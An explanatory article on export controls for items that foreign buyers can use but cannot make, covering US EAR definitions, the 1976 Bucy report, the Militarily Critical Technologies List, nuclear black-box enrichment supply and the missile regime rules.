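# Export controls on items foreign users can use but cannot produce domestically

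## How export controls separate using a technology from making it

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign buyers. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both commercial and military uses. Some foreign buyers can use a controlled item but cannot make it. The main current example is advanced AI chips in China. Chinese companies have the data centres, electricity and engineers to run these chips, but they cannot yet make equally advanced ones domestically.

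The effect of an export control depends on what the buyer's country can already do. If the country makes the item itself, a foreign government's refusal to sell mainly means that the foreign exporters lose a sale and the country spends some extra money or time, or accepts lower quality. If the country can use the item but not make it, the same refusal prevents that use, at least until another supplier is found or a domestic factory starts production. A country that cannot make the item and lacks the power supply or trained operators to use it loses little for now when a supplier withholds it. Training and installation matter more to that country. These cases overlap, since a country may be able to make an older version, or a few units at high cost.

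When a foreign buyer can use a product but cannot make it, the supplier can choose what to withhold. It can refuse to sell the product, which prevents the buyer from using it. It can sell the product but withhold the machines, materials and know-how needed to make it, which keeps the buyer a customer. Or it can withhold all of these.

### The list, the licence and the destination

In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports of civilian and dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Congress set out the agency's present powers in a 2018 law, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of controlled items and a second list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten US national security and foreign policy. The Secretary requires licences and can attach conditions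 to them, suspend them or revoke them. Under the same law, the Secretary can impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the published rules, by sending it an individual notice that exporters call an is-informed letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* describes how exporters determine whether they need a licence. The exporter finds the entry that describes its product, notes the reasons for control, such as national security, nuclear nonproliferation or anti-terrorism, and looks up the destination in a chart with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell means that the export needs a licence unless a licence exception applies. In the bureau's example, a $10,000 item bound for Chad falls under a hypothetical entry with national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X for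 national security but not for anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence or an exception. The exception for low-value shipments doesn't apply because its limit is $5,000.

The Commerce Control List and Commerce Country Chart are used to determine whether an export needs a licence based on the item and its destination. BIS also requires licences based on what an item will be used for (end-use controls) or who will use it (end-user controls). These controls can apply to a shipment that would otherwise not need a licence.

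Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives one of ten categories, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter after it gives one of five product groups, and these groups are where the US list separates a thing from the means of making it:

- A: the products themselves, from whole machines down to their components
- B: the equipment that factories use to make, test and inspect products
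- C: materials
- D: software
- E: technology, which here means technical knowledge

Advanced AI chips are listed in 3A090, an A entry. Machines for making chips are in 3B entries, and the know-how behind the chips is in 3E001, which BIS cites in its rules as "3E001 (for 3A090)". Similarly, 4E980 covers technology for the development, production or use of items in 4A980. The list can therefore control both a product and everything that goes into it. A government could also deny only production by listing the relevant items in groups B to E but not the product itself, or deny only use by listing just the product.

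The letters do not separate use from production completely, though. A chipmaking machine is a finished product for the company that built it and a means of production for the chip. A factory that buys the machine cannot make one itself, but uses it to produce chips. Anyone who wants to allow use and deny production has to specify which item in the chain they mean.

### "Development", "production" and "use"

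Group E depends on terms defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*. As of August 2026, "technology" means information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for any of several narrower activities such as operation or repair. This includes information in a blueprint, information shared in conversation, and whatever a visitor can learn by looking at a machine.

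"Development" covers everything that comes before serial production, such as design research, building and testing prototypes, and planning a pilot run. "Production" covers every stage of making the item, from product engineering and assembly to the final quality checks. "Use" is defined by a fixed list instead of examples: "Operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing".

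The EAR's definition of "use" is much narrower than the ordinary meaning. In ordinary speech, using a technology means operating it to get its benefit, whether the user owns it, rents it or reaches it over a network. In the EAR, "use" technology is information, and because an "and" joins the six activities in the definition, the information has to serve all six. BIS confirmed this in *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older piece of guidance on foreign nationals, which
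 states that technology lacking any of the six attributes is not "use" technology for deemed export licensing. For example, a foreign engineer who learns to run and clean a listed machine, while the manufacturer's own technicians do the overhauls, has not received "use" technology. The category mostly covers the knowledge a buyer would need to keep a machine working without its maker, which is more than the buyer needs to operate it and benefit from it.

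Drafters can work around the narrow definition of "use". Under a note to the definition, an entry that names only some of the six activities covers just those, so an entry on "operation" technology covers only operating instructions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's foreign direct product rules extend US control to goods made abroad with listed US technology, software or equipment. One of these rules, on supercomputers in China, lists design, development and production with the same six activities and joins them with "or" instead of "and", so supplying a covered part for repair is enough to meet this condition.

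The term "required" also narrows controls on know-how, limiting them to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required", even though a factory needs all five to make the controlled product.

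This test works well against a buyer that already makes slower versions, since D and E are what it lacks. It works less well against a country with no such industry, because A, B and C may be most of what that country needs to learn, and the test leaves them uncontrolled unless another entry covers them. The rule is strict about D and E. Under a general note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Dual-Use List*, which a group of supplier states has agreed, "required" technology stays under control even when it is applicable to an uncontrolled item, so a buyer cannot get D and E by promising to build something slow.

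BIS also distinguishes the technology needed to copy a part from the knowledge behind its design and manufacture. "Build-to-print" technology is production technology that lets an already capable manufacturer make or repair a part from drawings, without help from the supplier and without learning the design method or detailed process know-how. A company can make good parts from such drawings for years and still be unable to design the next version. A 1976 Pentagon advisory report examined whether design and process know-how should be controlled more tightly than the products themselves.

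### What counts as an export

A licence requirement applies only when somebody does something that the law treats as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security definitions in force in April 2026, the basic case is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A reexport is a shipment or transmission of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country, such as when a Malaysian company passes a controlled server to another Malaysian company.

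Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export," to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A release occurs when inspection reveals the technology or source code, or when someone shares it in speech or writing. The rule covers only technology and source code, so a foreign researcher who runs calculations on a controlled computer in an American laboratory does not receive a deemed export just by running them.

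Nearly all of these rules concern items that move or secrets that are disclosed, but there is an exception for spacecraft. A person in the United States who transfers the registration, control or ownership of certain satellites to a foreign person has exported them, even if they stay in the same orbit. BIS can evidently treat a change of control as an export if it writes that into the rules. The April 2026 definitions had no such clause for computers, and the question of whether using a computer remotely is an export was left for the November 2026 rule.

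### Adding and dropping entries

According to *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018), most items on national control lists come from lists that groups of states agreed decades ago, though a single state or region may add some of its own. For dual-use goods, the main group is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members include the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, but not China, as its *Control Lists* page shows. A state must be a producer or exporter to join. The group decides by consensus, so one member can hold up a new entry.

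The members' test for a dual-use entry appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018). An item should be a major or key element for the "indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities". Members then also evaluate it on

- foreign availability outside the participating states;
- whether they can control its export effectively;
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively;
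- whether another regime already controls it.

The first test covers both use and production, and the criteria contain no guidance on treating them differently. An item qualifies if it helps a country either field a weapon or build one. The second test, often called controllability, became the main issue in the argument over supercomputers in the 1990s.

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, traced this kind of cooperation to three assumptions: that governments can know whom to target, can control the transfer of technology between countries, and can define the items. Evans found that this view constantly conflicts with another, which treats dual-use technology as a question of what companies can sell. The criteria allow for some of the second view, since foreign availability is partly about lost sales.

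American law has a formal procedure for assessing foreign availability, but only for items under national security controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the EAR, a company can claim that a control is pointless because the destination can get the item anyway. The item must be available in fact, from a non-US source, in sufficient quantity, and of comparable quality. An item can be "available in fact" because it is produced inside the country or because a third country supplies it. For countries under national security controls, "sufficient" means enough to meet their *military* needs, so a claim could succeed even if the country's civilian economy were badly short of the item.

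The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide such a company's claim. If the Secretary upholds it, he or she lifts the national security control or approves the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The President can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then actively pursue negotiations with the governments of the countries whose suppliers supply the item.

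The text of this procedure is old, which makes it hard to tell how much the procedure is used in practice. The text still lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Bulgaria and Romania as controlled countries, though all five are now members of Wassenaar. It also rests on sections of the Export Administration Act that Congress repealed in 2018, as the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* (2020) records. The duty itself survived the repeal, since the 2018 law in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items make a control ineffective, along with "a mechanism to address that disparity".

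Congress wrote a separate test for newer technologies in section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. Officials from several agencies must identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that the law does not already class as critical under certain other headings. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. The public can also comment.

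The exceptions in section 4817 come closer than anything else in these laws to separating use from production. The Secretary need not require a licence when a company transfers equipment, together with the technology to operate it, if the foreign buyer could not use that equipment to produce critical technologies. A similar exception covers finished items that the company generally offers to its customers along with the associated technology. The Secretary may still require a licence in either case, and controls under other sections still apply.

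A country's inability to make an item meets only half of one criterion in Part 768, which covers both domestic production and supply from third countries. If third-country supply is also missing, a control is feasible, because the buyer has no other source when the suppliers refuse to sell. But feasibility is not a reason to impose a control. The few countries that can build magnetic resonance scanners, for example, could probably keep them out of many foreign hospitals.

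The argument for a control has to rest on what the buyer would do with the item and what harm refusing the sale would cause. Under the U.S. Code, Congress's policy is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" to restrict items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to significantly further foreign policy or meet an international obligation. Congress also tied national security to American leadership in science and manufacturing, which depends on companies that can compete abroad. A refusal also gives the buyer a reason to build its own factories, known as domestic substitution. If the factories succeed, the control is no longer feasible because the buyer can make the item itself.

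### Sale, rental and service over a network

A producer that decides to let a foreign customer use an item, but not make it, can sell the item, rent it out, or keep it and sell access to it over a network. These options differ in what the supplier can still take back if relations worsen.

After selling an item, the seller can still withhold what the buyer will want later, such as spare parts, repairs, software updates and further units. For complicated machines this can give the seller strong leverage, which weakens as the buyer learns to do its own maintenance, the kind of knowledge that "use" technology describes. Some hardware also needs a software key that the seller renews. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies such keys under the same entry as the hardware they unlock. If a new licence requirement takes effect after the sale, for example because BIS has added the buyer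 to its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, it also applies to later keys. This rule does not cover keys that only unlock dormant functions. The buyer can also take the machine apart and study it, though for something like an advanced chip, knowing the layout is far from enough to manufacture it.

The owner of a rented item keeps title and can demand the item back or refuse to renew the rental. How useful those rights are depends on where the item is. As the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the term, a person has "effective control" of an item by keeping physical possession of it or by securing it somewhere like a bonded warehouse or a locked exhibition hall. An owner whose machine is running in the customer's own building has neither kind of control. To get it back, the owner needs the customer's cooperation or a court in the customer's country, and title may not help much if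 that country's government wants the machine to stay. An owner who can't recover the machine has roughly the same control as a seller, through parts, service and keys.

A supplier that provides a service over a network keeps the machine and sends the customer results. It can close a single account within minutes, cap how much a customer uses, and see at least some of what the customer is doing. The customer has no hardware to resell or dismantle. But the supplier cannot recall results it has already delivered, and a finished weapon simulation or trained AI model remains useful to the customer after the account is closed.

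## The 1976 Bucy report and the case for controlling know-how instead of products

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon's head of research and engineering asked an advisory panel to study how exports of American technology affected US defence. The panel's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), recommended guarding the knowledge of how to design and make products while still selling most of the products abroad. It became known as the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments.

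The panel was thinking almost entirely of Communist countries. Trade with them had grown during détente, and the panel believed that they could already use many Western products and now most wanted the know-how to produce them, so that they could stop relying on imports from the West.

The report drew on the work of four subcommittees, which covered airframes, jet engines, instrumentation and solid-state devices such as chips. Their members came from the Pentagon and companies like Boeing, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and Intel. Each subcommittee surveyed its industry in the United States, Europe and East Asia, assessed what Communist countries could do, and looked at how technology reached them. They found the critical knowledge in design and development for jet engines, in manufacturing for chips, and in the "corporate memory" of experienced teams for airframes. But all four concluded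 that "the detail of how to do things" mattered more than basic science or finished goods.

### The argument

The task force's case runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that masters design and manufacturing gains a lasting ability, and can build further advances on it.
2. A government that releases know-how can't take it back or control where it goes next.
3. Selling a product usually teaches the buyer little about how to design or make it.
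4. Licensing officials have limited time, and they spend too much of it on product sales.
5. **Thus:** governments should concentrate their controls on know-how and free most products.

The point about officials' time came from the licensing office's own figures. The office received more than 200 applications a day, 20 to 25 of them for Communist countries, and decided only about a third of those within three weeks. The task force accepted that freeing most products from control would let some undesirable technology through, but thought closer scrutiny of the few dangerous transactions was worth it.

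The case for controlling know-how instead of products depends mainly on the claim that selling a product rarely reveals how to make it. If a buyer could learn to make a jet engine by taking one apart, selling the engine would give away the know-how too. The subcommittees thought reverse engineering rarely revealed current design and manufacturing methods. *NATO Standardization and Technology Transfer* (Gessert, Heverly and Pettijohn 1977), a study for the Pentagon, also says that it rarely succeeds with sophisticated systems unless the seller helps. But the study cites the Bucy report approvingly on this point, so it is weak independent evidence.

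Soviet computers are a harder test of the Bucy claim. A 1982 CIA report, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), found that Soviet and East European engineers had saved a good deal of time, manpower and risk by patterning their Ryad series of large computers on IBM's 360 and 370 machines. They were also building minicomputers that directly copied Western models. But the CIA also credited know-how that the Soviet bloc had bought or stolen, and it reported that problems with fabrication, production and software had long held Soviet computing back. The copied designs gave engineers a proven target, but they still had to learn how to manufacture it. This is compatible with a weaker version of the Bucy claim, that a product can help a rival choose a design without teaching it the manufacturing process.

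The claim that product sales transfer little capability is also ambiguous. A sale may transfer little capability to *produce* the item, but it immediately transfers the capability to *use* it, which may be all that a buyer unable to make the item wants.

### Keystone equipment and active transfer

The task force named three kinds of export that deserved the closest control:

- Arrays of design and manufacturing know-how, meaning detailed instructions together with enough teaching for the buyer to design and produce a broad range of products.
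- "Keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection or testing.
- Products that come with extensive information on operation, application or maintenance, as large computers and jet engines often did. Some design knowledge leaks out this way, although it is usually dated.

A keystone machine is the one that completes a production line. A factory may have all the general-purpose machines it needs and still be unable to make a strategic product because it lacks one unusual machine. Selling it that machine may let it produce in volume, though the sale doesn't convey how to design the product. Today's US controls on chipmaking tools are based on much the same idea.

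According to the CIA's report, for example, the Soviet Union legally bought American precision grinding machines in the 1970s to make the small, high-quality bearings that missile guidance systems need. The machines let Soviet factories produce these bearings in large volume sooner than they probably could have otherwise. The CIA thought the Soviets could have met the need with their own machines, but they would have taken longer and had to throw away an abnormally large share of the output. Several other countries also sold similar but slower machines, and a few of those would have been enough. An American refusal would therefore have done no more than delay the Soviets, unless the other suppliers had refused as well.

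To judge other transactions, the task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how effective they were. Methods ranked higher when the supplier played a more active part. All four subcommittees gave top marks to joint ventures and to turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, and low marks to trade exhibits, sales literature and products sold without maintenance and operating data. The legal form of a deal mattered much less than the teaching that came with it. A bare patent licence ranked near the bottom, while a licence with extensive teaching ranked near the top.

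Active transfer also requires the receiver to have a clear goal, competent people, and an industry that can supply parts and equipment. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had all three.

The task force called its ranking "obviously arbitrary", though it was struck by how closely the subcommittees agreed. Their members were judging from experience, and many worked for companies that wanted to sell products abroad and keep their methods from competitors. Fogleman and Viator (1990), in *The Critical Technologies Approach*, noted that Bucy had told Congress much the same thing in 1974, before the task force existed. They did not doubt his patriotism, but thought he saw the country's interests as identical to those of Texas Instruments. Bucy had also warned that selling know-how to state-owned firms would create competitors that need not make a profit. This does not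 make the argument wrong, but selling products while keeping the methods secret was already good business before it became a security doctrine.

### Evolutionary and revolutionary advances

The task force aimed to preserve "lead time", the period for which the United States stays ahead, and did not expect to deny know-how forever. A lagging country tends to catch up anyway, because it benefits from both its own work and whatever spreads from the leaders.

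The task force therefore based the strictness of controls on how the United States had gained its lead in a technology. If the United States and the buyer's country were both improving the same technology in small steps, officials should compare what the buyer would gain now with what it would soon achieve by itself. They could approve the export once the difference was small. If the American lead came from a revolutionary advance, meaning a conceptual break with current practice, officials should refuse to release any of its key elements except to certain allies. The task force thought such advances were easier to protect because few people understand them at first, and those who do know how valuable they are.

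The task force recognised, however, that know-how many small steps ahead of the buyer's could have the same effect as a revolutionary advance. For a country that cannot make an item at all, nearly any complete package of production know-how would be such a jump, so the rule favours refusing to export that know-how.

The rule is not worded quite consistently. In the headline version, the decision depends on whether a technology would be revolutionary *for the receiving country*, while in the detailed recommendations it depends on whether the United States owes its lead to a revolutionary gain. A method that American factories have used for years could therefore be denied export under the headline version but weighed case by case under the recommendations.

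### End-use promises and military products

Governments often approved a sale if the buyer promised to use the item only for civilian purposes. The task force had little faith in such end-use statements and did not want governments to rely on them for know-how or for machines that could make strategic parts. People take know-how with them wherever they go, and such machines can be used to make strategic parts regardless of what the buyer has signed.

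It was only slightly more hopeful about products. Sellers of large computers sometimes had to keep staff at the customer's site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the machine was used. But this made the seller responsible for informing on its own customer and put its employees at risk in a foreign country without diplomatic protection. The penalties for violations were also mild. Large computer installations also trained programmers and technicians, and no inspection could stop the state from redirecting their skills to military work. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that products transfer little know-how, since the buyer gains know-how by using the product, though not the know-how to build another.

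Experience seems to have justified the distrust. The Soviet Union equipped its Kama truck plant with more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European production equipment and technology. According to the CIA, Soviet forces in Afghanistan later drove trucks built at the plant.

The task force preferred to judge products by their "intrinsic utility", meaning what an item enables its user to do, regardless of what the buyer says about it. The main exception to its focus on know-how was products of direct military significance, which were to stay under control even if the buyer could learn nothing from them. The task force expected these products to be few and left it to the Defense Department to specify them.

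Two floating drydocks show how important that exception is. The Soviet Union bought them from the West for civilian use, then sent one to its Pacific Fleet in 1978 and the other to its Northern Fleet in 1981. According to the Congressional Research Service reprint, they were the only drydocks in either fleet's area that could service the new Kiev-class aircraft carriers. They were so large that no Soviet shipyard could have built them without making major changes to its facilities and interrupting weapons programmes. The Soviets could use the docks without needing to copy them.

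The know-how argument leads to the wrong decision on drydocks. A drydock sale would rank low on the transfer scale, and withholding construction methods would have made no difference to the navy that received the finished docks. The intrinsic utility test works better because an official applying it would ask which ships the dock can lift. But a dock that lifts an aircraft carrier can presumably lift a large merchant ship as well, and the task force gave no measure of how much military utility is too much. It had a fairly developed theory of when to withhold production know-how, but only an exception and a good question to guide decisions about withholding use. This gap matters for any dual-use product valued mainly for its use, including the powerful scientific computers that the CIA expected the Soviets to seek for weapons design and that US officials later tried to control with speed thresholds.

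### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

Secretary of Defense Harold Brown issued an interim policy on technology exports in August 1977. Two years later, Congress put the task force's three categories into law almost word for word in *The Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979). This became known as the critical technologies approach. The act required the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with primary emphasis on know-how, keystone equipment and goods that come with sophisticated know-how. As later amended, it limited the list to items that controlled countries neither had nor could get elsewhere, and that would allow a significant advance in one of their military systems. The list had to be "sufficiently specific to guide" licensing officials. The amended act also adopted the other half of Bucy's proposal by requiring that tighter controls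 on critical technology and keystone equipment come with "suitable reductions" in controls on their products.

The Militarily Critical Technologies List, first published in 1980, was not itself a control list. The Defense Department was supposed to identify what was critical, and the Commerce Department would then incorporate the entries into its own list. The list was difficult to use even inside the Pentagon. Van Atta, Gandle and Cauley found in *Integrating the Critical Technologies Approach into the Defense Export Control Process* that one deputy director's office was handling every incoming case under the act's new time limits. They doubted that the office could assess every case properly and did not expect it to get more staff.

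Meanwhile the list grew, and by the early 1980s the classified version had over 700 pages, with another 10,000 pages of documentation, according to Fogleman and Viator. The unclassified version of 1986 had 243 pages, so exporters saw much less than the officials who judged them. David Wilson, who co-chaired a working group of defence officials and universities, told Congress in 1983 that the list seemed to be "a catalog of all technologies in the country today".

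Some of this growth was probably inherent in the approach. A rule can define a product by its speed or size, but know-how is hard to separate from general engineering, and general engineering from science. A senior State Department official testified in the same year that nearly all new technology had some direct or indirect military application. Bucy insisted that science should flow freely, but defense officials extended the approach to the scientific know-how behind applications. Fogleman and Viator argued that the resulting uncertainty stifled research.

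The promised easing of product controls came slowly. In 1987 a draft report by a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that export controls directly cost the US economy about $9.3 billion a year and 188,000 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The estimate covered the whole system of controls, not this list in particular, and Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, dismissed the panel's members as largely interested parties. Steve Gould, a consultant to the panel, complained in *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* that the Defense Department had "really sat on" the process for removing items that the Soviets could already get.

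Licensing officials eventually stopped relying on the list. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Technologies* (2006) that the list rarely informed export control decisions. The Pentagon responded by doubling the programme's budget to $4 million and updating every section at least once, but in 2011 it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and stopped the updates. When GAO published *Protecting Defense Technologies* in 2013, the list had 20 sections and more than 500 datasheets. Export control officials still called it outdated and too broad, and the Pentagon's own reviewers asked experts they knew instead. Staff who protected weapons against tampering or tracked industrial espionage did find it useful, perhaps because a broad reference work suits those tasks better than it suits deciding whether to approve a particular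 sale.

In 2015 the Pentagon sought release from its legal duty to maintain the list. The Commerce Department objected that the request would have to be repeated every year and could complicate renewal of the whole act. The DoD Inspector General (2016) then judged the list ineffective and found that the Pentagon was using the Commerce Control List and the separate munitions list instead.

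## Nuclear enrichment and missile production under the supplier regimes

Two groups of supplier states have rules that separate a product from the means of making it, much as the Bucy panel did. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sell reactors and fuel to countries that accept inspections, but are far more reluctant to sell the plants that make the fuel. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) rarely sell large missiles, and their rules forbid selling the factories that make them. The NSG has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China, and the MTCR has 35. Neither group's rules are legally binding, so each government has to apply them through its own export laws.

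### Reactors, fuel and the plants that make fuel

Most power reactors run on uranium that has been enriched until 3 to 5 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235. The same technology can enrich uranium further, until it is usable in a bomb. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium, the other main bomb material, from spent reactor fuel. A country that imports its fuel and has no enrichment or reprocessing plant can generate nuclear electricity but cannot easily get material for a weapon.

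The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, does not distinguish between equipment for using nuclear material and equipment for producing it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the relevant article, which covers equipment for the "processing, use or production" of plutonium and enriched uranium. A party may supply any of this equipment for peaceful purposes to a country without nuclear weapons, as long as the nuclear material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts the material.

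In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The enlarged group published its first guidelines in 1978, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

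The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) sets out the conditions of supply. A buyer without nuclear weapons must rule out any explosive use and accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that rely on other suppliers. A country that meets these conditions can usually buy reactors and fuel. The newest edition of the guidelines appeared on 21 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) described the changes members had adopted since 2023 as changes to the lists of items.

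Enrichment and reprocessing plants face a stricter test. In the IAEA (2003) edition, suppliers only had to "exercise restraint". Since the IAEA (2011) edition, they should refuse unless the buyer, at a minimum:

- belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it;
- has no serious safeguards breach pending before the IAEA's board;
- follows the NSG guidelines and has reported effective export controls to the UN Security Council;
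- has an agreement with the supplier on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer;
- has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection and to IAEA safety standards.

The buyer must also accept the IAEA's more intrusive inspections under an Additional Protocol or, until then, take part in a regional accounting arrangement. The second option suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency. Even when a buyer meets the conditions, suppliers should encourage it to choose a plant with supplier or multinational participation instead of a purely national one.

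### Black-box supply

Under the guidelines, a supplier that sells an enrichment plant should avoid transferring the design and manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, and should seek the buyer's agreement to take the plant "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication of the facilities". The buyer still receives what it needs to run the plant safely and satisfy its regulators. People in the industry call this arrangement a black box. The guidelines have no equivalent rule for reprocessing.

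A black-box customer can produce enriched uranium but cannot produce centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich it. The customer is in the same position as a factory that has bought one of the Bucy report's keystone machines. Because the plant stands on the customer's territory, a government that expelled the inspectors could try to make weapons material with it, even if it could never build a second plant. The supplier should therefore also seek a legally binding promise that nobody will use the plant to enrich uranium above 20 per cent, and try to build the plant to make such enrichment difficult.

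The best-known black-box plants use centrifuges designed by Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s. A Urenco subsidiary opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010. In France, the state-controlled company now called Orano began commercial production at its Georges Besse II plant in 2011. A separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, makes the centrifuges for both plants. Orano owns half of it, but under a treaty signed in 2005, Orano's plant operators do not get the manufacturing secrets. A 1992 agreement with the three Urenco governments protects the technology in the United States.

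These plants show that a customer can enrich uranium on an industrial scale with machines it doesn't know how to make. They are a weak test of whether the black box stops copying, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment methods. The NSG's conditions apply to countries without nuclear weapons, so the Urenco governments, not the NSG, insisted on secrecy here. The arrangement still limits the United States, because the US Department of Energy interprets its international agreements as barring the use of Urenco's product for weapons purposes. The department has funded work on an American centrifuge partly for that reason.

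Russia supplied China with centrifuge plants from the 1990s without transferring the manufacturing technology, but by the 2010s China was running domestically made centrifuges. It is not publicly known how much Chinese engineers learned from the Russian machines.

### Fuel supply assurances

A country without an enrichment plant depends on foreign suppliers, who might cut it off in a political dispute. Under the guidelines, suppliers should help such countries use the international fuel market. Several governments have also set up reserves in case the market fails. Russia keeps one at Angarsk in Siberia, and the IAEA owns another at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan.

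The IAEA's board approved its fuel bank in December 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large power reactor's core. A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere and it complies with its safeguards obligations. The bank might supply one country for a few years during a dispute, but it is far too small to replace a major supplier.

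Supporters of fuel assurances hoped that countries would see less reason to enrich. Some wanted an explicit bargain, and in 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in a 2009 agreement with the United States and has since built four reactors. But many developing countries objected to giving up what they regard as a right under the NPT, and the IAEA bank does not require its customers to give it up. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the six countries that abstained when the IAEA board approved the bank.

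Iran has a more specific grievance. In the 1970s it lent France about a billion dollars for an enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10 per cent share in the plant's company, Eurodif. The two countries fell out after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich at home. A government that wants to keep the option of building a bomb could give the same reason, and a fuel bank would not serve that aim.

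The wider complaint is that suppliers decide the rules for everyone else. In 2000 the NPT's parties asked that supplier guidelines "not hamper the development of nuclear energy for peaceful uses". The NSG replies, in a history published by the IAEA, that its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This is the suppliers' own account, and a count of refusals leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected to be refused.

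### The missile rule

The MTCR guidelines, first issued in 1987, divide controlled items into two categories. Category I covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems and the factories specially designed to make them. Category II covers less sensitive items, many of them dual-use.

There is a "strong presumption to deny" sales of complete Category I missiles, whatever the buyer wants them for. A government can still approve a sale on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the selling government takes responsibility for the end use. Governments are not to approve any transfer of Category I production facilities "until further notice", and this rule has no such exception. It has been in place for more than 30 years, as it also appears in the January 1993 text that the Aerospace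 Corporation (2021) reproduces.

The MTCR is much stricter about products than the NSG, probably because a missile is ready for military use when it arrives, while a reactor under safeguards supplies electricity. Exporting a missile factory is worse still, because the buyer can keep making missiles after relations with the supplier have broken down and can sell them to others.

The flat refusal is also limited to production *facilities*. Under the guidelines, design and production know-how is subject to "as great a degree of scrutiny and control" as the equipment it belongs to, so know-how for a Category I missile faces a strong presumption of denial rather than a ban. A buyer of a complete missile must also promise not to copy it without the seller's consent.

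### US changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has been making it easier to sell finished systems, especially drones. In 2020 it began treating some large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). An earlier American proposal to the other MTCR members would not have changed the treatment of complete factories or of the technology for developing and producing complete systems.

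In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and told officials to consider exports of some Category I missiles, drones and space rockets case by case for partners with strong export controls. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the policy excludes "complete production facilities" with everything a partner would need to make a Category I system independently. The words "complete" and "independently" seem to allow a partner to make some of the parts. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, welcomed the policy partly because they expected it to allow more licensed production and co-production with allies.

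The Trump administration announced in September 2025 that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. This made it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, Reuters (2025) reported. In January 2026, an interim rule eased licensing for some civil drones, including long-range crop sprayers and cargo drones, though exporters still have notification and reporting duties, according to DroneXL (2026). A further rule, which took effect on 13 August, extended the easing beyond finished drones to some components, software and technology, the law firm Steptoe reported.

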